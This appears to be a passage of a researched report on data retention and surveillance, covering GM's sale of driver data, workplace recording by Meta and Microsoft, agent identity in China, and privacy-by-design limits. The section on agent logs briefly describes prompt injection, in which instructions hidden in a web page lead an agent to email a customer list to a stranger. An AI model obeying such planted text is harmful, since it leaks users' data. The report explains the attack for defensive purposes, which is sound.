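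GM also sold more data than an insurer could need. Insurance Journal's *GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe* (2026) reports that the data included names, phone numbers, home addresses and the places where drivers had parked. The California Attorney General argued in a complaint that parking locations are no use for rating someone's driving, but can reveal visits to a clinic, a place of worship or a protest. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations, but GM sent them to LexisNexis.

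Most drivers enrolled at the dealership while buying a car. Dealers' staff allegedly earned bonuses for signing people up, and GM ranked dealerships against each other by enrolment. The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* describes the consent screen, which offered safety and diagnostic notifications. Anyone who accepted those was also enrolled in Smart Driver, and some people didn't realise they had joined.

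GM lost track of who was enrolled. The states allege that it told more than 370,000 customers they were not enrolled when they were. It later removed them without notice, but did not withdraw the data it had already sold. The feature operated from 2016 until 2024, when the New York Times exposed the sales and GM shut it down.

### The order and the lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced its complaint against GM in January 2025 and finalized its order on 14 January 2026. For five years, GM may not disclose location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must get customers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as giving a location to emergency services. It must also let people obtain and delete their data, and opt out of collection.

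The states have pursued their own cases, and drivers have sued separately.

| Case | Position in early November 2026 | Main terms or demands |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Order final since 14 January 2026 | Five-year ban on disclosure to consumer reporting agencies; consent, access and deletion duties for 20 years |
| California | Settled in May 2026 | $12.75 million; five-year ban on sales to consumer reporting agencies |
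| 36 states | Settled on 29 October 2026 | $220 million; express consent; less data collected; closer oversight of dealers |
| Texas | Lawsuit continuing | Up to $10,000 per offence; deletion of the data |
| Drivers' class action | Lawsuit continuing | Drivers dispute that they consented |

GM argues in the class action that its user terms allowed it to share driver data, according to The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026). GM told Smalley that its settlement with the states concerned a product it had already discontinued.

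The two state settlements will cost GM more than eleven times what it earned from the sales. California's officials put its revenue from them at about $20 million nationwide. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* gives the number of drivers affected as nearly 10.3 million, so GM made about $2 per driver. The penalties should discourage other carmakers, but only if they expect somebody to find out. A company that put the chance of discovery below about one in twelve could still expect to profit from such sales, and GM's went on for years before a newspaper reported them.

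### Who could have refused, and what would have stopped it

Police departments that owned Flock cameras could decline to join the national lookup, as a quarter of police customers had, or negotiate their contracts, as Boston did. Drivers had no choice except to avoid roads with cameras. GM's customers formally had a choice, but the consent screen and the dealers' bonuses made it nearly meaningless. The companies buying driving data could also refuse it, and Verisk turned down the most sensitive data.

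Fewer people knew about GM's sales than about Flock's searches. GM, the brokers and the insurers knew about the sales, but drivers had no log to request and no public body to ask. Police departments held the logs of Flock searches, and public records laws let reporters and campaigners obtain them. Even so, according to Live Science, NPR found that city officials around the country had not realised how widely their data was shared. A council that approves cameras for its own police can easily assume that only its own police will use the data.

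A rule against standing access would have stopped most of the pooled searches. Each outside agency would have to ask the camera's owner about a specific case, and a person there would decide. The Texas search would have covered only the officer's own department's cameras, unless other departments had agreed to help. The rule would slow the pursuit of a stolen car across county lines, but police could still share alerts for listed vehicles without sharing everyone's history. It would not have stopped the sheriff's office in Warren County from searching its own cameras on behalf of federal agents, or the employees in Savannah from looking up their relatives.

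For the sale of driving records, the rule would be a ban on passing them to data brokers, like the five-year ban the FTC imposed on GM. A consent requirement is weaker, because GM already claimed to have consent. Limiting how insurers may use the data would also have been too weak. California law already barred insurers from using such data to set rates, so GM's sales should not have raised premiums there, but GM still sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians, including where they had parked.

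## Recording and identification for workplace robots and software agents

A software agent has to see some of what is on a computer to work on it, whereas General Motors could have run its emergency service without recording how hard drivers braked.

Many agents work in a loop. The agent's software sends a picture of the screen to an AI model, which replies with one action, such as a click or some text to type. The software performs the action, then takes another picture. If booking a dentist appointment takes 40 steps, the company running the model receives 40 pictures of the user's screen, any of which might show a message from a colleague that popped up in the corner. Other agents connect directly to a mailbox or calendar instead of taking pictures, so they receive less visual information but often more text.

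| What the agent needs | What it reveals | Who could ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the screen | Whatever is open at that moment, including other people's messages | The employer, on a work computer; police or a party to a lawsuit, from whoever stores the images |
| Access to accounts | Often a whole mailbox or calendar, when the task needs one entry | The account's administrator; police, from the account provider |
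| A log of its actions | The user's instructions in their own words, and the time of each step | The employer, the agent's provider, auditors, courts |
| An identity others can check | Which services the agent used and, once someone links it to a name, for whom | Each service, for its own records; police or a court, for the name |

Employers have the easiest access to the records that workplace robots and software agents make, because they usually own the computers, accounts and logs and don't have to ask anyone. American law mostly allows this, and states that regulate it, such as New York, mainly require employers to give notice.

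Outsiders need a legal order to get a software agent's logs, and they have already used such orders to get chatbot records. In 2025 a New York judge ordered OpenAI, which the New York Times was suing over copyright, to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The judge later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Forbes reported the same year on a federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's records. An agent's log would also show what the software did in the user's accounts, but there seems to be no public case yet of police obtaining one.

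### Microsoft's screenshot history

Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024, takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft presented it as private because the images stayed on the user's computer. Within weeks, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont showed that Recall stored the text it extracted from the images in an ordinary database file, which malicious software could copy. Another researcher published a tool to copy it.

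In June Microsoft made Recall optional, then left it out when the computers it was built for went on sale. The redesigned version, released to the public in April 2025, encrypts the screenshots and requires a face, fingerprint or PIN before showing them. On work computers, an administrator can block Recall but can't start the recording without the employee's agreement. This rule prevents the most obvious misuse by employers, as long as Microsoft keeps it.

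The first version's harms are known only from demonstrations, since Microsoft withdrew it before general release. Even with the data stored locally, an abusive partner who knew the PIN, or police with a warrant for the laptop, could still access a long history of someone's activity.

### Meta's recording of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on their work computers and take some screenshots. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a memo seen by Reuters. The tool, called the Model Capability Initiative, would run on a list of work apps and websites. It was meant to teach Meta's models things they did badly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help just by doing their jobs.

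Meta promised to use its recordings of employees' mouse movements and keystrokes only for AI training. heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training* reports that a spokesperson said the tool had nothing to do with surveillance or performance reviews.

Meta announced the recording, so it isn't function creep in Koops's sense, but employees had good reasons to object. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work". The company was also preparing to cut up to a fifth of its workforce. At first nobody could opt out. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the tool and that they worried it would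 capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

On 22 June Meta halted the programme because data from it had become accessible to the whole company. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) attributes this to a mistake in access permissions, not an intruder. According to an internal notice quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the exposed data spanned 45,000 database tables and included prompts, private conversations and "people and performance data". Quartz (2026) reported that one employee also mentioned personal tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

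It isn't known whether Meta broke its promise about how it would use the data. A manager could apparently have opened a subordinate's private conversations, but there is no evidence that one did. The promise covered what the data would be used for, whereas the failure was in controlling who could open them. In April, two months before the exposure, the OECD's *Meta's Employee Monitoring for AI Training Sparks Privacy Concerns and Staff Protests* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, had classed the programme as a hazard because privacy breaches were plausible but nobody had reported one.

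By mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta had indicated that it would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained what it did with the data or whether it trained any model on them. The petition had won only the pause button, and Meta stopped the recording only after a security failure. European data protection rules may be why the tool covered only American staff, since The Next Web expects such logging to conflict with them, but Meta hasn't given that as its reason.

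Meta is an unusually well-documented case because its employees leaked memos and protested on internal forums. Workers elsewhere often know less. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) cites an investigation by three American universities, which found that some of the most widely used workplace monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. This resembles GM's sale of driving records, except that the customer here is the employer rather than the person whose data is shared.

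Bussewitz also describes how managers can use an ordinary record to measure performance. Managers at a medical clinic tracked the number and length of a pharmacist's appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. She often needed interpreters for patients who spoke little English, which makes appointments longer, but the recorded times wouldn't show the reason.

AI companies also collect finished work. Roytburg mentions a report that OpenAI asked contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential. The contractors decide what counts as confidential, and a former employer or a client named in a file may never learn about the upload.

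### Cameras on workers and in homes

As described earlier, robots already at work supply training data to their manufacturers. But a company that wants to teach a robot to fold laundry first needs recordings of people folding it. In November 2025 the Los Angeles Times described workers at a data company in southern India who folded towels with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The same month an American start-up, Build AI, released about 10,000 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of more than 2,000 factory workers.

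The two arrangements carry different risks. Someone hired to fold towels for a camera is paid to make a recording and can do it in a bare room, whereas a camera worn on a production line records an ordinary job and also films the people at the next bench. The video shows how fast the wearer works and when they stop, so a factory owner could also use it to rank staff. That is only a possibility so far, and there is little public evidence about what these workers agreed to or who else may watch the video.

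The clearest case of harm in a home involves iRobot's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba, including one of a woman on a toilet, had appeared in private social media groups. iRobot had collected the images to help the robots recognise objects and had sent them to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, whose contractors in Venezuela posted some of them online.

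iRobot said that the robots had special hardware and software that its customers' machines lacked, and that the testers had signed agreements. Some testers later told the magazine that they felt misled. The case shows how people paid to label images can leak them, but it isn't evidence that ordinary Roombas sent such pictures to anyone. Nor did the images acquire a new official use. Each extra firm that handled them gave more people a chance to copy them.

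### Why companies keep logs of agents

There are good reasons to record what an agent does. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them as if they came from its user. If the agent then emails a customer list to a stranger, the company needs to find out which page contained the instructions, what the agent sent, and which other accounts it could reach. Without a log, the company may not even notice the leak.

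Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose recording each step from the source data through the model's inference and recommendation to the decision, the action and its effect. They also propose adding an entry each time one agent hands work to another. This would help to settle who was at fault when several agents were involved. A log can also protect an agent's owner. If the agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key that nobody else holds, an unsigned message attributed to it is weak evidence against the owner.

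These reasons support some records more than others. To settle a dispute over a payment, a bank needs to know which agent paid whom, when, and on what instruction, but it doesn't need pictures of the customer's inbox. Engineers have a better case for screenshots when they are working out why a model clicked the wrong button, but they rarely need every user's screenshots. Fraud investigators may need the bare record of actions for months, because victims often notice the fraud late.

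### Splitting the knowledge of who owns an agent

A log may show exactly what an agent did without showing whom to sue. Companies that sell identity systems for agents usually solve this by tying every agent to a named person or firm and letting the operator see everything it does. The builders of China's national identity system for agents chose a different arrangement, which they describe in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. Two government bodies each hold half of the link between an agent and its owner:

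1. The owner proves their identity once, including a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, which belongs to the economic planning agency.
2. The owner registers each agent with the Center, which issues a digital credential. The Center then knows which agents belong to a number, and only the ministry knows whose number it is.
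3. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents a proof made from the credential. The service learns that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who, and keeps the proof.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to identify its owner. Only that authority sees both halves.

This protects owners from companies quite well. A shop can't sell or leak an owner's name it never had, and a thief who breaks into one of the two databases gets only half of the information linking an agent to its owner. But a person defrauded by an agent can't find out who owns it without starting a legal process.

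This separation protects owners much less well from the state, because both bodies belong to the same government and no software blocks an improper order. The owner isn't told about a trace made during legal proceedings. Each body may log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs, so an inspector looking for abuse would see only part of each trace. Letting one inspector read both logs would make misuse easier to detect, but it would also create another party able to link agents to people.

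The builders accept that no protocol can stop legislators from widening the grounds for a trace until tracing becomes routine monitoring. They concede that a cryptographic design, in which several key holders must cooperate to reveal a name, would resist abuse better. But they expect the state to appoint the key holders, who would presumably cooperate with any order the law allowed. They instead propose an independent oversight body, regular reviews with expiry dates for tracing powers, and published statistics, none of which is part of the system.

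Monitoring could also grow without any change to the tracing rules. The Center can see all the agents registered to one reference number, which gives it a profile that lacks only a name. An agent's public identifier is the same at every service, so services that pooled their records could track it across them. An agent that books one household's appointments will reveal its owner whatever the identity system does. The Center can also disable all of one person's agents on a formal request from an authorised agency, a power that may matter more to most people than tracing. The builders say nobody has settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

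Registration is voluntary under present law, but the pressure to register will grow as more services require the credential. China is also standardising agent identity more broadly. In June, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on a national framework with a unified identity system. The framework consists of non-binding guidance documents that cover identity codes and how agents find and communicate with each other, according to the Chinese report *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026). It is unclear how far the framework and the two-body system will share identifiers.

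There is little evidence on the two-body system itself. Its builders wrote before the launch, scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, and report no data from its use. The first author's company also owns part of the joint venture that runs it. The builders plan to publish how often authorities trace an owner, if the government clears the figure. They warn that a count of zero could mean that the system deters misuse, is too new, or has hardly any users.

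## Limits built into the design

China's agent registry splits its records between two offices, but someone with the right order can still combine them. A stricter design keeps no records, so police can't demand them, agencies can't pool them and companies can't sell them. San Francisco police, for example, could not get cabin video of the yoga studio burglar because Waymo had already deleted it, and a better warrant would not have helped.

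Limits built into the design are probably the best argument for regulating infrastructure, and people have already tried them in cars, phones, plate readers and street cameras. These limits differ in cost and in how much they depend on the operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the system, continuing to want them.

### Cameras that watch the driver

Since July 2026, all new cars and vans in the European Union have needed a system that warns distracted drivers, as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced. In practice, this is a camera pointed at the driver's face. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) require a warning when a driver looks down at a lap, phone or gear lever for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or 6 seconds at 20 km/h or above. Manufacturers may allow 1.5 seconds more in difficult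 conditions. The system therefore needs to store little beyond the last few seconds.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires manufacturers to design the warning systems so that they "do not continuously record nor retain any data other than what is necessary" for their purpose within a closed loop, so the data stay inside the system that uses them. The data must be "immediately deleted after processing" and "shall not be accessible or made available to third parties at any time". The technical rules also forbid the system to identify the driver.

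A carmaker that sold distraction scores to insurers, as General Motors sold braking records, would break this rule as soon as it released the data. The article makes no exception for drivers who consent, so a carmaker could not avoid the rule by showing buyers a consent screen at the dealership.

The limits mainly hinder people who want to review past events. A crash investigator can't use the system to find out whether the driver was reading a message. Engineers can't collect and study every customer's false alarms. That data would be useful, because n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reports that the beeping annoys testers.

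n-tv also reports that data protection specialists are satisfied. But there is little public evidence about whether cars comply. Before a model goes on sale, a test driver looks at up to 14 places in the cabin, such as a knee or the glove box, and the testers check that a warning follows. The manufacturer also submits documents on what triggers the warnings and how it validated them. Neither the test procedure nor the list of documents covers what the system stores or deletes. The testing body must confirm that the car meets all the technical criteria, including the privacy clause, but the rules don't tell it how to check that one.

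Once the cars are on the road, national authorities and courts are mainly responsible for enforcing data protection law, according to a written answer from the Commission (European Parliament, 2025). No authority seems to have published an inspection of what the cameras store. Ismail (2026) complains in *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe. US Isn’t Far Behind* that requiring a closed loop is much easier than enforcing one. The Commission must report by 7 July 2027 on whether the new safety systems work as intended, and could examine storage then.

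A larger gap is that the rule limits the warning system but not the camera. The technical rules expressly let the warning system use cameras that the car already has. If a carmaker adds a second feature, such as recognising the driver's face to adjust the seat, the limits on the warning system don't obviously apply to it. General data protection law does apply, but consent may be enough to satisfy it. The camera that Parliament's safety mandate has put in every new car could therefore be used for other purposes. The arrangement may also spread, since a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation in March 2026 that draws on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

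Fixed cameras can work on the same principle. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) describes a camera that detects objects in each image, then immediately releases the memory holding the image without saving the image to disk or sending it anywhere. A small language model on the device turns the detections into a short text alert, and only that text may leave the device. The paper treats the image as the only personal data involved, which seems too generous, since an alert that someone came in by the back door at 2 a.m. is also information about whoever lives there.

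### Radio messages under changing names

A car that sends V2X messages can't keep the data in them private, because other vehicles have to receive them. Each car broadcasts ten times a second in the American design and between one and ten times a second in the European one, depending on how the car is moving. The messages are unencrypted, and a receiver within roughly 300 metres can pick them up.

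Each message carries a digital signature so that nobody can fake a warning from a braking lorry. Receivers check the signature against a certificate, and if a car used one certificate for life, that certificate would identify it as a number plate does. The American scheme therefore issues each car 20 certificates valid for the same week, and the car switches between them about every five minutes. The certificates contain no name. Several separate bodies run the scheme, so no single one can tell which certificates belong to the same car.

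Changing certificates stops the simplest kind of tracking, in which someone searches a log for one permanent identifier. It works much less well against someone who is receiving the car's messages when the certificate changes. At 50 km/h a car moves about 1.4 metres between messages. If one certificate disappears and another appears 1.4 metres further on, at the same speed and heading, it is the same car. The messages also include the vehicle's length and width, which do not change with the certificate.

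In *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (2010), Björn Wiedersheim and colleagues simulated an eavesdropper who could receive every message sent by vehicles in an area. Their tracking software predicted where each vehicle would be next and matched new messages to the predictions. It reconstructed long journeys for most vehicles, even though they kept changing pseudonyms.

Few eavesdroppers could afford receivers everywhere, so Jonathan Petit and colleagues tested a cheaper attack on the University of Twente campus in the Netherlands. In *Connected Vehicles: Surveillance Threat and Mitigation* (2015), they report on a 16-day trial with one transmitting vehicle and two receivers at junctions. They could tell which of two zones the vehicle was in 78% of the time, and which road it was on 40% of the time. Because there were no other transmitting vehicles to confuse it with, the trial is better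 evidence of how much two receivers can detect than of how well pseudonyms hide a car in traffic.

A rough calculation suggests that sparse receivers could seldom follow a car from one certificate to the next under the American scheme. A receiver with a 300-metre range covers 600 metres of a straight road, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in 43 seconds. If the car switches certificates every 300 seconds, a switch will happen within range in only about one pass in seven. On the other passes, the receiver picks up a single certificate and can't link it to the next one.

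But the car has only 20 certificates for the week. A commuter who passes the same receiver ten times, with a certificate chosen at random each time, has a 93% chance of using at least one twice. The receiver's operator would then know, for example, that the car that passed on Tuesday morning also passed on Thursday evening. A single repeat links only two of the ten passes, and the car uses new certificates the next week. More certificates would reduce the problem, but someone has to issue them, store them and revoke them if a car misbehaves.

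Cars could also stop transmitting for a few seconds at each switch, so that several of them become mixed up. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 42 metres in three seconds and may change places with another. But it would give no warning of its presence during that time, so a safety engineer could reasonably reject the idea.

The pseudonyms limit what cars reveal, but not what the owners of the receivers do with the messages. A road agency that installs roadside units at every junction can log each message and keep it for as long as it likes. A strict limit on how long the agency may keep those messages would probably protect drivers more than faster certificate changes would.

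### Location histories on phones

The detective in the Chandler hit-and-run case sent warrants to Waymo and Google. Today the Waymo warrant might still produce video, but the Google warrant would probably produce nothing.

Google used to keep a database called Location History on its servers. For users who had switched it on, it recorded their position to within about 20 metres every two minutes, or up to 720 points a day. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people had enabled it and that police used warrants to search it thousands of times a year. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move these histories to users' phones, and it can no longer provide them in response to a warrant. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that such requests are searches. Justice Alito argued that Google's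 move made the case not worth hearing.

Police can still get a suspect's location history by seizing the phone and obtaining a warrant to search it. They can no longer ask Google who was near a bank at a certain time, because answering that requires everyone's records in one place, and the records are now stored on individual phones. This seems a good limit, because police can still search people they already suspect but not everyone who happened to be nearby.

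Police do lose useful evidence under this design. In *Chatrie*, Google's data led police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union from a list of nearby phones to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The drawback for users is smaller. Someone who loses a phone without a backup also loses its location history.

The main weakness is that Google changed only its own database. NC Criminal Law notes that many other apps still collect locations, including that of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them. Phone companies also have records of which masts a phone has used, though these are usually less precise than Google's data were. Google's change has therefore made reverse searches harder and less complete but has not ended them.

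### Plate records that last three minutes

Plate readers can also work with almost no archive. New Hampshire's statute requires police to purge each plate record within three minutes of capturing it. They may keep a record that led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or that identified a vehicle in a missing or wanted person broadcast. The law also prohibits sending records anywhere, which is important because they could otherwise be copied before the purge.

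Other states allow police much longer, with exceptions for investigations. The last column assumes a camera that reads 10,000 plates a day.

| State | Usual limit on police plate records | Records held by one camera |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | About 21 |
| Maine | 21 days | 210,000 |
| Minnesota | 60 days | 600,000 |
| Arkansas | 150 days | 1.5 million |

The Texas officer who searched for a woman after an abortion would have found no travel history on New Hampshire's police cameras, and a federal agent could not have obtained one through a friendly sheriff's office there. Live alerts would still have worked, and some would still have been wrong. A three-minute limit on keeping records would not have prevented police from stopping Amber Newell at gunpoint because of an outdated entry on the alert list.

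Deleting records quickly hinders investigations of crimes that are reported late. If a shopkeeper finds a broken window at eight in the morning, a New Hampshire detective can't look up which cars passed at three. Flock's figures on how soon police search suggest that a limit of a few days would preserve much of this use, while a limit of three minutes removes nearly all of it. Whether that loss is too great depends on how many of those searches help solve a crime, which the company's figures don't establish.

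A statute is harder to change than a vendor's default, such as Flock's seven-day retention period, because the legislature has to vote on it. But someone still has to check that police delete the records. An auditor could do this quite easily by driving a known plate past a reader and searching for it four minutes later. A statute on police readers also may not cover a private company's cameras, so a robotaxi might hold legible video of plates that police had to delete.

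### A street camera that applications cannot record from

These designs suit systems that do one job. A city usually wants one set of cameras to do several, and some of those jobs need data collected over weeks or from many places. Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for such cities in *CityOS* and have built a prototype. The system runs on a small computer at each junction, between the camera and the applications. Developers can write their own applications, but these can see and send out only what the system allows.

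| Class of access | What the application gets | What may leave the junction | Applications in the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the scene | Current images, by default reduced to boxes and object types | Short-range broadcasts to nearby devices | Collision alerts; live parking spaces |
| One place over time | Totals with random noise added | The noisy totals | Traffic dashboard; parking forecasts |
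| Several places | Noisy totals built from encrypted reports by people's phones | Measurement requests to nearby phones | Popularity of subway routes |

For the first class, the system runs each application in a sealed container without network access or permanent storage. It replaces the container before its contents pass a set age, between seconds and a few minutes. The collision alert needs two seconds of movement to tell a car on a collision course from one that is just close. On a desktop graphics card, replacing containers caused almost no loss of video once they lasted ten seconds or more. On the smaller computer, which represents what a city might mount at a junction, the system dropped about 17% of frames, which is a lot for something meant to warn pedestrians.

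Someone could still stand near a junction and record the broadcasts. In the researchers' simulation, an eavesdropper drove around Midtown Manhattan for an hour and passed 147 of about 540 junctions. The driver captured 0.11% of people's activity across the area if each junction held 30 seconds of output, and 0.95% if each held five minutes.

### The privacy budget

The other two classes use differential privacy, which adds random noise to published totals. Its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

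For measurements across several places, each person's phone has a weekly budget of ε, and each report uses part of it. In the subway test, each report uses 0.5. If the budget is 5, a woman who commutes by subway five days a week makes ten trips, and her phone's ten reports use all of it. If she then takes the subway to a clinic on Saturday, her phone sends no report, and the statistics don't include that trip. The budget resets to 5 the next week.

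The protection for a single trip is strong. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that she made a particular journey, one report at ε = 0.5 can raise that to about 1.6% at most. The formal guarantee for the whole week is much weaker, because a total ε of 5 allows the odds to rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148. A 1% suspicion about her overall pattern of travel could in theory rise to 60%. That worst case assumes an attacker with nearly perfect knowledge of everyone else, and real attackers would learn far less. But the budget renews every week, so a year's reports could reveal more than one week's.

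Cavicchioli and colleagues tested the budget on smart-card records from the Hangzhou metro, covering 29.2 million trips by nearly five million riders over 25 days. They compared the noisy estimates of traffic between stations with the true numbers. An error of 0.08 means the estimates were typically off by about 8%.

| Weekly budget | Reports per rider per week | Error in weekly totals | Error in daily totals |
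|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.028 |

A budget of 5 works well because 93% of riders made no more than ten trips a week. Hourly totals were inaccurate even with an unlimited budget, with an error of 0.32, because each covered only about nine trips.

These results assume that every phone can detect whether its owner is entering the subway, leaving it or changing trains. Phones can tell walking, cycling and driving apart with 99.7% accuracy on clean data, and the researchers take this as a sign that the subway estimates would be close to ideal. That looks optimistic, because they also say that telling an entry from an exit may require matching the phone's movements to a figure on camera, and the score on that harder task was 0.72 out of 1. Even a score of 0.9 gave an error of up to 0.49 in the weekly totals. A real system might do little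 more than rank the busiest routes.

The totals for a single place have a similar problem. In a test on 30 days of bicycle counts from New York's Williamsburg Bridge, at ε = 1, the error was 0.08 for twelve-hour totals but 2.77 for hourly totals, meaning the typical hourly error was nearly three times the true count. The noise has to be large partly because the camera loses track of people and counts them again. In test videos, it gave one person as many as nine identities. Hourly figures would be better at a busier junction, since the noise stays the same as the count grows, but they would be no use to a planner studying a quiet cycle lane at 6 a.m.

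### Crash logs, rare events and software updates

Engineers and investigators can fairly object that some data have to be kept. European law addresses this for ordinary cars by requiring an event data recorder, which stores things like speed and braking just before, during and just after a collision. Every new passenger car has had one since July 2024. According to Agence Europe, the European Parliament insisted that the device should not record permanently and that the data should stay in the vehicle. Investigators read the data through a socket in the car or from the airbag control unit. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that they may use the data only for accident investigations and safety improvements, not for continuous monitoring.

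The regulation also forbids the recorder from storing anything that identifies the car or its owner. This helps protect privacy if somebody compiles a database of crashes, but it does little for an individual driver, since the person plugging a cable into a wrecked car can usually see whose car it is.

A robotaxi crash is harder to investigate from the car's data recorder alone. The recorder would show that the car braked late, but not whether a pedestrian had stepped out from behind a van, so investigators also need video. They need footage of the crash, and perhaps of a day or two of ordinary driving in case someone makes an allegation late. That justifies keeping street footage for a short fixed period, but not for as long as it might be useful.

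BMW Group also wants sensor and video data from customers' cars, to refine functions such as emergency braking. But the events that engineers most need are rare. A fleet that drives two million miles a week at an average of 20 mph would record 100,000 hours of video. If it saved a 30-second clip once every 100 miles, it would keep 167 hours, or about 0.17%. Engineers would also want some ordinary driving for comparison, but a random sample would be enough. They could not search old footage for something nobody had thought of when the car drove past, and this limit would help protect people from surveillance.

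Software updates are a more serious objection because they can change the limit itself. Operators can replace the software on almost all of these systems overnight, so a cabin camera that now deletes its images could later keep them. The European Commission's technical rules let roadworthiness inspectors check the integrity of the warning system's software electronically, but only where the car's design allows it and the necessary data are available. An inspector who confirms that the software is the approved version still has to rely on whoever approved it to have checked whether it stores data.

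### An operator who wants a new use

The operator could change its mind, because the police ask or an insurer offers money. The designs differ in how much past data it would still have and in what it would have to do to start recording.

| Design | Older records | What the operator must do to record from now on |
|---|---|---|
| European driver cameras | Deleted after processing | Send out an update and break the regulation, or add a separate feature |
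| Changing V2X certificates | Whatever receivers have logged | Install more receivers and keep the logs |
| Location history on phones | On users' phones | Change the app so that it uploads again |
| Three-minute plate records | Deleted, apart from matches | Break the statute or get it amended |
| CityOS | Mostly deleted within minutes; some running totals last days | Replace the software on its own junction computers |

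Except for the V2X scheme, the designs protect past data quite well. An operator can't hand over records of last month's journeys if it never had them, whatever a court orders. This is safer than a long retention period that the operator merely promises to respect, or a short one that a court can suspend, as the New York judge did when ordering OpenAI to keep chat logs.

None of the designs fully protects against later changes in use. CityOS protects well against a developer who wants to collect more data than the application needs, which is the threat its builders had in mind. They trust whoever runs the junction computers. If one agency runs them all, they assume that policy will stop it from exchanging data between junctions by other means, and they treat broad government surveillance as out of scope. San Diego's council might have welcomed CityOS in 2016, because with it GE could not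 have sold surveillance as an extra application on the same terms. But CityOS would not have stopped the city from removing the software two years later at the request of the police.

Google's change is somewhat sturdier, because a new upload would affect hundreds of millions of phones and security researchers can examine what an app sends. The European and New Hampshire rules bind even unwilling operators, but they depend on inspections that are either weak or hard to find any record of. The best protection combines a law that requires the limit with a design that leaves the operator little to hide from inspectors.

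Limits in the hardware would be the hardest for an operator to undo. An induction loop, a wire under the road that senses the metal in passing cars, can count traffic, but no software update will let it read a license plate. Stewart and colleagues describe on-chip sensors, some of which have no wireless connection. They distinguish these sensors from "edge" devices, which process data nearby but may still send the raw recording to a server, so a product advertised as processing data on the device may not keep it there.

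If San Diego had installed induction loops instead of cameras, it would have had no video for police to request. But a loop can't detect a child running into the road, and cities can't adapt it to useful new purposes later.

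## Legal limits on purpose and access

A self-driving car needs more detailed sensing than an induction loop provides to avoid children, and the company that runs it has good reasons to keep some of the video. Lawmakers can allow such records and still restrict who may use them, and for what. The European Union has a general rule on the purposes for which such records may be used. Germany and Singapore each passed a statute for one particular system. In the United States, much depends on how the Supreme Court reads the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches.

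### Compatible purposes and the police exception

Purpose limitation is in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The stated purpose has to be precise, and European regulators advised in 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. When an organisation wants to use the data for something new, Article 6(4) lists what it has to consider in judging whether the new purpose is compatible:

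- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could do to those people
- whether there are safeguards, such as encryption or coded identifiers

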